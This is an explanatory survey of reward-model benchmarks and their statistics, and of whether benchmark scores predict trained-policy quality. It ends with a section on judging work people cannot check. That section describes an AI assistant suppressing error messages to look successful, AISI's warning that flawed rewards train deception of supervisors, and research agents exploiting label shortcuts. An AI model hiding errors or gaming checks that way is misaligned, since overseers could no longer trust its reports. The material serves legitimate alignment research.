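RewardBench 2 tests precise instruction following with 160 items. A score of 40% on them has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/160), or 7.6 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 48%. In the main results that Malik and colleagues published, 23 of the 25 models scored within that range. Each item is worth about 0.6 points, so scores of 41.2 and 41.9 differ by one item.

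The average over all six domains is more precise, but not precise enough to distinguish the top models. The same formula gives a margin of error of about 2.2 points for the leader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, if each Ties question counts as either right or wrong. The top eight models were all within 1.9 points of each other.

When two reward models are scored on the same test, the items on which they disagree help show whether the gap between their scores is real. Suppose one model gets 72 of 160 items right and the other gets 64, a lead of 5 points. If only the first model is right on 24 items and only the second is right on 16, the lead has a margin of error of 7.7 points and could easily be luck. If those counts are nine and one, the margin of error is 3.8 points and the lead is probably real. Readers cannot make this check from a leaderboard that lists only total scores.

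When questions are related, the true margin of error is larger than the formula gives. For example, RM-Bench's nine comparisons per prompt are not independent. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), which tests decisions governed by rules, keeps related answers in groups when it estimates uncertainty. It draws groups at random 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and rescores every model on each draw. The spread in the differences between models' scores shows how much those differences depend on the choice of questions. *RGDT-Bench* also trains each reward model three times, because two training runs with the same data can give different results.

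### Scoring models that write judgements

A benchmark can score a scalar reward model just by comparing the numbers it outputs, but the score of a generative reward model or language-model judge also depends on what the model is prompted to produce.

Malik and colleagues tried two methods. In one, the judge sees all four answers and picks the best. In the other, it rates each answer separately from 1 to 10. If the right answer ties for the top rating, the judge gets half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. A judge that rates everything 7 therefore scores 25%, the same as guessing. Ties were common. The researchers reported whichever method worked better for each judge. This avoids penalizing a judge for an unsuitable prompt, but it gives judges two chances at a good score, while scalar models get only one.

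Having a judge choose directly between two answers avoids most ties but introduces order effects. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of content on 20% of pairs, and is right on 80% of the rest. It scores 84% if the right answer always comes first and 64% if it always comes second. Putting the answers in random order, as Frick and colleagues do, gives an expected score of 74%. Random order stops the benchmark from rewarding a preference for one position, but choices made regardless of content still lower the judge's score.

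Asking the judge about every pair in both orders takes twice as many queries and shows which choices depend on position. The benchmark can then award half a point when only one of the two choices is right, which again gives a score of 74%, or award a point only when both are right, which gives 64%. Two benchmarks can therefore report scores ten points apart for the same judge. Four answers in one prompt can be ordered in 24 ways, so testing every order is rarely practical.

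A judge that compares two answers has information that a scalar reward model lacks, since a scalar model scores each answer without seeing the other. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) rates each answer and also chooses between them, and its training includes a penalty when the ratings and the choice conflict. The paper warns that the judge's RM-Bench scores, which come from such comparisons, are not directly comparable with those of scalar reward models. The same caution applies to tables that list both kinds of reward model together.

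Judges sometimes give no usable verdict. Zhou and colleagues found that some judges gave neutral responses to questions about harmful content because of their own safety rules. A low safety score may therefore mean that the judge did not compare the answers, even if it could identify the better one.

### Changing the wording but keeping the meaning

reWordBench, by Wu and colleagues at Meta and MIT, tests whether reward models rely on surface clues by altering RewardBench's questions and answers in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some changes follow a template, such as adding ten quotation marks before and after the text. Others imitate ordinary variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Each of the rest is specific to one subject, such as renaming the variables in a program.

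The clearest example is in RewardBench's math problems, where every right solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". When researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. Since the mathematics was unchanged, much of the original score had depended on the format.

Wu and colleagues tested seven leading scalar models and three generative ones from late 2024. All were sensitive to such changes, and the accuracy of some fell below 50%. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, so the original scores were unreliable even for identifying the best model.

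The researchers then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores:

loss = (score − label)² + 10 × (score − paraphrase's score)²

The table compares its accuracy with that of a model trained only on the first term. The altered columns average over all the changes that apply to each kind of question.

| Questions | Standard, original | Standard, altered | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, altered |
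|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The standard model lost between 9 and 21 points. The paraphrase-trained model was worse on all the original questions but better on three of the four altered sets. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would therefore have picked the more fragile model. Paraphrase training also helped with changes quite unlike paraphrasing.

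Some of the 28 changes are designed to fool the reward model. One adds the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct program and "# good" to every line of a wrong one. A drop in accuracy from this change shows that someone could fool the model, but it is weaker evidence of how the model performs in ordinary use than a drop caused by typing errors.

Editing an answer can also change its meaning by accident. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase answers, and 39 of the 40 paraphrases checked by hand kept their meaning. The exception answered a question with only one correct response, such as the name of a country, where different wording makes the answer wrong.

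Accuracy changes only when a reward model reverses its choice. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measures smaller effects by calculating the Bradley-Terry probability for each pair before and after a change. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.70, accuracy stays the same but the gap between the scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85. The paper divides the average fall by the standard deviation of the falls to get an effect size. To test whether the fall could be due to chance, it repeatedly flips the signs of individual differences at random and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed one.

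Zang and colleagues applied ten changes to RM-Bench's chat questions and tested 26 reward models, including two from Skywork-Reward-V2. When the answers were translated into another language, the paper counts 21 models as failing, although its detailed results show a significant loss of confidence in 22. Replacing important words with synonyms significantly affected 20. For the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the effect size was 0.55 for translation and 0.45 for synonyms, but making answers longer did not lower its confidence. The paper describes translation and synonym replacement as altering an answer's core meaning, so some of the lost confidence may be justified.

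*RMGAP* (2026) rewords the prompt and checks whether the reward model still ranks the answers in the same order. A model can fail by changing the order of the lower-ranked answers, even if it always puts the best answer first. Such changes matter little for best-of-N but more for training methods that use every answer's score.

### Averages that hide a weakness

Most benchmarks average the scores from their parts into one number. Suppose one reward model scores 80% in each of six domains, and another scores 90% in five and 30% in the sixth. Both average 80%, but a policy trained with the second reward model can learn to exploit that model's errors in the sixth domain.

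The averages in RewardBench 2 hide differences between models on individual skills. Gemini 2.5 Flash and QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model, differ by only half a point overall, but on precise instruction following Gemini scored 55.3 and QRM 37.2. QRM made up the difference with higher scores on factuality, safety and focus, which would not help a developer whose users ask for answers in an exact format.

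The average also depends on how the benchmark weights its parts. Malik and colleagues give all six domains equal weight, so each of the 102 Ties questions counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 Focus questions. If every question had equal weight, the three largest domains would account for most of the average.

Among the top ten reward models in RMB, those that did better on helpfulness tended to do worse on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues ranked the models on each quality separately, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.57. The harmlessness score is itself an average of uneven results. On scenarios involving sex, some models were right more than 70% of the time while others did worse than guessing.

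Frick and colleagues therefore also tried scoring a reward model by its weakest categories. Taking the lowest raw score would mostly pick out whichever category is hardest for everyone, so they first rescale each category:

rescaled score = (score − average of all models) / standard deviation of all models

A reward model's lowest rescaled score shows where it falls furthest behind other models. It does not reveal weaknesses that all the models share, and it is noisier than an average because a small category can produce an unusually low score by chance. Publishing each category's score and margin of error avoids having to choose between the average and the minimum.

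## Whether benchmark scores predict the quality of the trained model

Benchmarks let developers choose a reward model without training a policy against every candidate. Malik and colleagues could score a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 in about eight minutes, while each of their policy-training experiments took two days on 16 GPUs. A benchmark is useful for this only if it picks the reward models that would do well in policy training. Teams that ran both benchmarks and policy training found that benchmark scores predict best-of-N results much better than policy-training results.

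### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

To test PPE, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They picked popular general-purpose reward models that scored well on RewardBench because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart.

The policy wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena. Each of the nine reward models scored all the answers. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring answer became the chosen answer in a preference pair, and an answer from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one. The researchers used the same random places for all nine, so any difference between the sets of pairs came from the reward models. They then trained a copy of the policy on each set with DPO.

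Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing answers from the nine trained policies and three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The table shows the resulting Arena scores beside each reward model's accuracy on the two halves of PPE.

| Reward model | Accuracy, human votes | Accuracy, checkable answers | Arena score of policy |
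|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| None (untrained policy) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
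| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy scored 38 points higher than the untrained one, so it should win about 55% of their comparisons. Only the top four policies clearly improved on the untrained one. Four reward models that had done well on RewardBench gave no measurable gain, and the largest of them, with 340 billion parameters, came last. Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with slightly worse policies.

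Accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores best, with a correlation of 0.71 in the table, compared with 0.60 for accuracy on checkable answers. When Frick and colleagues used each reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories instead of an average, the correlation rose to 0.80, which fits the idea that policies exploit a reward model's weaknesses.

How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models was almost useless for predicting the quality of the policy trained with it. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had a rank correlation of 0.95 with human voters, the highest of the nine reward models, but its policy did no better than the untrained one. InternLM2-7B-Reward had a rank correlation of only 0.76 and produced the third-best policy. This is probably because errors on single answers cancel out in a ranking of models but not in training.

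Nine reward models are too few for firm conclusions. A correlation of 0.80 from nine cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.96, so the weakest categories could easily have predicted better than the average by luck, especially as the researchers compared many combinations of measures and categories. The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which several of the PPE researchers had helped to develop. Without them, the correlation between accuracy on votes and Arena score falls from 0.71 to 0.28.

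Voters' preferences in style may also have strengthened the correlations, because Arena visitors supplied both the benchmark's preference labels and the votes on the trained models. When Frick and colleagues corrected the Arena scores for style, the correlations with the human-vote measures fell slightly, while correlations with the measures based on checkable answers did not change.

### RewardBench 2 and best-of-N

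Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N with 113 reward models. An open language model called Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Each reward model then picked the answer it scored highest. Across the reward models, the average quality of the picked answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the score on RewardBench 2.

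The Factuality domain was the best single predictor, probably because noticing false statements helps with many kinds of tasks. The Mathematics domain predicted results on both coding and mathematics. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, but none of the seven tests directly measures the skills these two domains cover.

The high correlation depends partly on which model writes the answers. The researchers also tried three stronger models, but more of those models' answers were correct, so choosing among them made less difference. With these models, results on the different tests no longer correlated even with one another. Benchmark scores are therefore likely to matter less than the correlation of 0.87 suggests when a developer applies best-of-N to a strong policy and easy prompts.

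### RewardBench 2 and policy training

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. An existing version trained with DPO on the same preference data as many of the reward models averaged 60.3.

The table shows nine of the 17 runs. Tulu and Skywork, in the second column, are sets of preference pairs. The researchers trained some reward models on flipped preferences to make them bad.

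| Base of reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B RL | Both | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
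| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

Very bad reward models produced bad policies, so RewardBench 2 can rule those models out. Above a benchmark score of about 50, policy quality levelled off. Nine reward models built on Tulu and trained at least partly on the Tulu pairs scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the scores of the policies trained with them all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine.

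Reward models with a different origin from the policy did much worse. The one with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.9, came from Llama 8B Instruct. It was also the best of the 17 at best-of-16, but PPO with it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Llama 8B Instruct and Tulu share the same base, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training, so even a fairly small difference in origin seems to matter. The gap remained with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

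Two reward models built on Tulu but trained only on the Skywork pairs also gave smaller gains, with policies scoring 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, since those used in PPO came from the Tulu set. The answers may also matter, because Tulu 3 8B SFT generated some of those in the Tulu pairs. But familiar data can't be the whole explanation, since the Llama-based reward models were also trained on the Tulu pairs.

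Each PPO figure is the best result a reward model achieved across several settings and saved checkpoints. Picking the best checkpoint hides any later decline, so the experiment does not show which reward models would resist overoptimization longest. The researchers advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own policy's base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

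### Why training can be slow even when the ranking is right

Accuracy depends only on which answer the reward model scores higher, not by how much. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of this difference can determine how fast a policy improves.

Suppose a policy can give only two answers to a prompt, A and B, and chooses A with probability p. Training adjusts a single number, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), to raise the expected reward. The gradient, which determines the size of each step, is:

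gradient = p(1 − p) × (score of A − score of B)

If the policy chooses evenly between A and B, p is 0.5. A reward model that scores A at 1 and B at 0 gives a gradient of 0.25. One that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 ranks them in the same order but gives a gradient of only 0.005. At the same learning rate, the policy takes 50 times as long to move the same distance with the second reward model.

The penalty for drift adds a second problem. With a penalty strength of 0.05, the ideal trained policy chooses A almost every time if the gap is 1, but only 60% of the time if the gap is 0.02, however long training lasts.

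For prompts with many possible answers, the relevant quantity is reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of the policy's own answers to a prompt vary. It equals half the average squared gap between two answers drawn at random. In the two-answer example, it is 0.25 for the first reward model and 0.0001 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to:

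1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The actual time can grow by a larger factor. Between the two reward models in the example, the minimum grows about 14-fold and the actual time 50-fold.

The result leads to two others. First, training can be arbitrarily slow with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly, and fast with one that ranks nearly all pairs wrongly but scores one very good answer far above the rest. Second, the best reward model depends on the policy. A reward model that gives one good answer a high score and all others the same low score helps a policy that often writes that answer. A policy that almost never writes it gets the same score for nearly every sampled answer, so it has little to learn from. The proofs of these two results use a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every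 possible answer.

None of this applies to best-of-N, where only the order of the scores matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

### Testing reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, against several reward models. They treated the scores of ArmoRM, one of the nine reward models in the PPE experiment, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on pairs of answers labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts for which Pythia had written the answers. For the sixth, they used ArmoRM's own scores but divided them by a thousand on half the prompts. This kept every ranking correct but almost removed the gaps between scores on those prompts.

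| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

True reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken scores than with less accurate ones. For roughly the first two passes through the prompts, some of the imperfect reward models even did better than ArmoRM, the model that defined true reward. With longer training, the true reward from the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could fall. High variance in the scores therefore helps most when training is short.

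After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, but the researchers had deliberately built the perfectly accurate, slow reward model, which strongly affects the figure because there were so few cases.

We cannot separate the two explanations using the five ordinary reward models. The table shows that those with higher variance were also more accurate on the policy's own answers, so either quality could have helped. The five models do show that accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading, since the one that was most accurate on those answers was the least accurate on the policy's.

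High variance alone is not enough. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several policies, the reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. Its own scores rose the most in training, but the true reward did not, because the model was inaccurate. The reward model that gave the best result differed from policy to policy.

### What normalisation changes

Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies their variance by 100, but whether rescaling helps with a low variance depends on which scores the developer rescales together.

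Razin and colleagues had already put their reward models on a common scale by dividing each model's scores by a single standard deviation, computed over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. This does not widen narrow gaps between scores for the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to one prompt 3.02 and 3.00, and two answers to another −2.98 and −3.00. The standard deviation of all four scores is about 3, so dividing by it shrinks each gap from 0.02 to less than 0.01.

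GRPO, in contrast, divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each prompt's group of answers. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 then give the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0, +1 and −1, so the 50-fold difference in the two-answer example disappears. This step should also largely correct for the other reward model's shrunken scores, because dividing all of a prompt's scores by 1,000 also divides their standard deviation by 1,000. Razin and colleagues did not test this. Their main comparison used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other answers to the prompt but does not divide by the standard deviation. They used GRPO only to retest whether different policies need different reward models.

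The strongest practical objection to the theory is that GRPO, a popular algorithm, already removes one cause of slow training by normalising rewards within each prompt. But this normalisation treats all gaps between rewards alike, so a gap of 0.02 that is only noise in the reward model gets as much weight as a real difference of 1. GRPO also can't help when every sampled answer gets the same score.

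### Harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that some errors don't harm training and others speed it up.

Their main example involves an excellent answer with a true reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8 and three bad ones with −1. The policy starts with a 5% chance of writing the excellent answer and a 50% chance of writing the mediocre one, and the bad answers share the rest. In the simplest version of the theory, training pushes each answer up or down by:

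push = probability × (reward − average reward)

The average reward at the start is 0, so the excellent answer gets a push of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the mediocre one gets 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40. The mediocre answer gains eight times as fast because the policy produces it much more often. It soon displaces the excellent answer, and progress stalls. Training can eventually recover, but the delay becomes arbitrarily long as the excellent answer's starting probability shrinks.

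Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, which lowers the average to −0.9. The excellent answer's push is 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.10, and the mediocre answer's is 0.50 × −0.1, or −0.05, so the policy moves to the excellent answer without first moving to the mediocre one. The error makes the reward model less accurate but training faster. The problem may not arise if the two answers have enough in common, because learning to write one also makes the other more likely.

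By the same reasoning, some errors barely matter. If a bad answer scores too high but still below the policy's average, training generally still makes it less likely. An error on an answer that the policy almost never writes also has little effect at first. Rare, overrated phrases can still lead to overoptimization, because the effect is guaranteed to be small only for a fixed amount of training. For the guarantee to cover longer training, the answer must be exponentially rarer.

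Rewards based on rules can cause the same stall. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to obey two rules in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point per rule, as a rubric with two equal criteria would. The other gave one point for obeying both rules and nothing otherwise. When one rule was much easier than the other, the policy trained with half points could learn only the easy one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy could learn both, but in roughly half the runs of that experiment it learned neither, because its answers too rarely earned any reward. These runs used GRPO, so normalising rewards within each prompt does not prevent this kind of stall.

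### Accuracy on training prompts and on RewardBench 2

Shang and colleagues used the theory to design a less strict measure of accuracy. Under this measure, a ranking is wrong only if the rejected answer scores at least as high as both the chosen answer and the average of the policy's own answers to the prompt. Suppose the chosen answer scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.4 and the policy's answers average 0.9. This ranking is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under the new measure, because training would make both answers less likely.

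The researchers trained four policies, with 1 billion to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models and repeated every run three times. Among the reward models that had RewardBench 2 scores, the scores ranged from 30.6 to 84.1, and a Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored highest. ArmoRM again supplied the true reward. The researchers measured each reward model's accuracy on the training prompts, using ArmoRM's preferences as the labels, and compared it with the gain in true reward.

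The new measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but neither predicted them well. Every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to answers that the policy was unlikely to write did not consistently help.

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on the training prompts, and its correlation with the gains was negative. The researchers had left out the Ties questions and relabelled the remaining items with ArmoRM's preferences, so both tests used the same standard of quality. The difference in predictive power must therefore come from the prompts and answers themselves.

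To show what a poor prediction costs, the paper calculates regret, the share of the best available gain that a developer loses by choosing the most accurate reward model:

regret = 100 × (best gain − gain from chosen model) / best gain

If the best reward model would raise the true reward by 0.50 and the chosen one raises it by 0.30, the regret is 40%. Regret was high when Shang and colleagues chose a reward model by its accuracy on RewardBench 2, and usually lowest when they chose by the new measure.

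ArmoRM is a doubtful substitute for human judgement, since it agreed with only 60.6% of the votes in PPE and the policy trained with it barely beat the untrained one on Chatbot Arena. But the new measure also had an advantage when a Skywork-Reward-V2 model supplied the true reward, and when a GPT model compared the trained policy's answers with the original's. The policies were small and training lasted only two passes through the prompts, so the results are weak evidence about long runs with large models.

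### Similar accuracy, different policies

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024), an earlier paper, also found that accuracy was an unreliable guide. A reward model's accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

*R-Align* (2026) describes an extreme case in which two generative reward models had similar benchmark scores, but training against one of them made the policy collapse. The paper proposes checking a reward model's reasons as well as its choices.

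Checking reasons can reveal faults that neither accuracy nor variance detects. Suppose the better answer in most benchmark pairs is correct and also has headings. A reward model that penalizes errors and one that rewards headings will make the same choices on those pairs and get similar scores. A policy trained against the second can learn to add headings to wrong answers, and the two reward models will disagree sharply on those answers. Their written reasons would have shown the difference before training began. The training results in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also suggest that reasons matter, but the reward model with better reasons in that study was also more accurate. *R-Align* compares models with similar scores, so it isolates the effect of the reasons better.

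### Why the studies disagree

Ma and colleagues, in contrast, report that scores on Personalized RewardBench correlate positively with downstream performance. PPE and the best-of-N test of RewardBench 2 also gave positive results. Much of the disagreement with the other studies probably comes from differences in how the experiments used the reward models, which reward models they included, and how closely the benchmark resembled the final test.

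Best-of-N and the DPO training in the PPE experiment use only the order of the reward model's scores, which is what accuracy measures. In the PPE experiment, the reward models only picked the chosen and rejected answers, so two models that ranked the answers the same way would have produced the same pairs, even if one had tiny gaps between its scores and the other had large ones. PPO and RLOO use the scores themselves, and they keep applying the reward model to new answers as the policy changes. Accuracy should therefore predict the trained model's quality less well in the experiments with PPO and RLOO, and it did.

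The correlation also depends heavily on how much the reward models differ in quality. Among the 12 PPO runs in which the reward model shared the policy's origin and had trained on the Tulu pairs, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and final result is 0.88. Without the three reward models trained on flipped preferences, it is about −0.25. RewardBench 2 scores can therefore be used to identify a very bad reward model, but not to choose among decent ones, which is what developers usually need to do. The PPE experiment included only reward models that did well on RewardBench, which may be why RewardBench scores did not predict its results.

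But a wide range does not guarantee a positive correlation. Shang and colleagues included both weak and strong reward models and still found a negative correlation for RewardBench 2. Their reward models came from many developers and had different base models and training data, while the 12 in the PPO comparison all came from one team and one family. Differences in origin can affect the trained model's quality more than differences in accuracy do, as happened with the Llama-based reward models.

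Benchmarks also predict better when their questions and labels resemble the final test. In the PPE experiment, most training prompts came from the same pool of Chatbot Arena conversations as the benchmark, and visitors to the same website judged the results. Personalized RewardBench may benefit similarly, since it defines a good answer by what a particular user wants. If the downstream test uses the same definition, a positive correlation shows that the benchmark works for personalisation, but not that it would predict gains in coding or mathematics.

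Without a full training run, a developer can still test a reward model under conditions closer to training by sampling the policy's answers to its training prompts, labelling some pairs, and measuring the reward model's accuracy on them. The developer can also use these samples to measure how far apart the reward model's scores are. But the correlations were weak even on training prompts, so a short trial run with each of the few best candidates is still the safer way to choose between them.

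## Rewards and benchmarks for work that people cannot judge reliably

A trial run helps a developer choose a reward model only if someone can judge the trained policy's answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code is safe to run or does what the user wanted, so their labels would be a poor ground truth.

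Some judges lack expertise. In an experiment from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), five people read pairs of blog posts and guessed which one a man had written. They were right about 60% of the time, while a language model trained on correct labels reached 80%. The human labels never contradicted one another, so checking them for consistency would not have revealed the errors. Other judges lack the time to check a long analysis, and some see only part of the work. ChatGPT users, for example, rate answers that draw on web pages they have not read.

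If judges cannot see some kinds of error, they may prefer an answer in which such an error is hidden to one in which it is disclosed. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score concealment higher, and a policy trained on its scores learns to conceal errors. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* that a flawed reward model can “actively train a model to deceive human supervisors without being caught”.

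AISI calls for research on training reward models without human labels, on judges who see only part of an output, and on contests to find flaws planted in reward models. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, it also asks for a benchmark that tests reward models on research advice and whose scores do not simply follow general progress in AI. Earlier experiments give some idea of what would work.

### Judges who see only part of the work

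In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse an AI assistant that has to install the software package CUDA. The judge sees only a log of the results. The assistant can suppress error messages, so when the log does not mention CUDA, the judge cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error.

The judge has to average over what might have happened:

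apparent value = sum of (judge's probability for each possibility × its true value)

Suppose skipping the installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error −4 and a hidden failure −5. If the judge thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure and otherwise means the installation was skipped, the judge will value the log at 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.5. The judge therefore prefers a silent log to a visible error, and the reward model learns to favour hiding errors. The preference reverses only if the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

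A judge that is too suspicious causes a different problem. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the judge assumes that no message means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce a long, unwanted log to prove it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and call the hiding of errors deceptive inflation.

They prove that at least one of these faults appears whenever the policy that looks best is not truly the best. The reason is that, on average over a policy's behaviour:

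apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If a policy looks better to judges than the best policy but is actually worse, the judges must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best policy. The first case is called deceptive inflation. The second is called overjustification, because the policy gives up true value to make its work more visible. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that judges choose sensibly given their beliefs, so real judges could cause worse problems.

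A developer who knows what the judges saw and believed can account for this when training the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action. The corrected method chose the right one in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the developer could learn only the average value of the two possibilities from the labels. If the judge thought them equally likely and the average was 3, both could be worth 3, or one could be worth 6 and the other 0, and more data cannot settle which is right.

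The method also needs an accurate model of each judge's beliefs, which is hard to get outside toy problems. When the labels leave no such ambiguity, small errors in that model cause only small errors in the learned reward.

AISI suggests using partial observation in benchmarks as a stand-in for human limits. Developers could keep a full record of what an AI agent did, show judges only part of it, and train a reward model on the judges' choices. They could then test the reward model against labels based on the full record. These labels provide reliable ground truth, but a judge who cannot see a file may make different mistakes from one who sees it but does not understand it.

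### Strong models trained on weak labels

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a weak language model in place of the human judge. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Their measure of success is:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

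If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the strong model trained with correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. Researchers hope that the strong model can already do the task and needs the labels only to learn which task it is.

On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. Reward models trained on ChatGPT preference data usually recovered only about 10%. This rose to between 30% and 40% when the researchers also trained the models on the text of the prompts and answers, without labels, and stopped training when accuracy peaked. They needed correct labels to find that peak, which a developer with unreliable judges would not have.

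The timing mattered because the students learned to copy their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the teacher's quality limits the student and that training for too long makes the student fit the teacher's errors.

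The 2023 results are now out of date for small models. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. They spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem and recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

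The improvement did not carry over to a large model. One of the agents' methods had recovered 78% of the gap in the small test, but when the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 and production data, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The agents also found shortcuts. On coding problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models were usually right, so they could predict the labels without judging the code.

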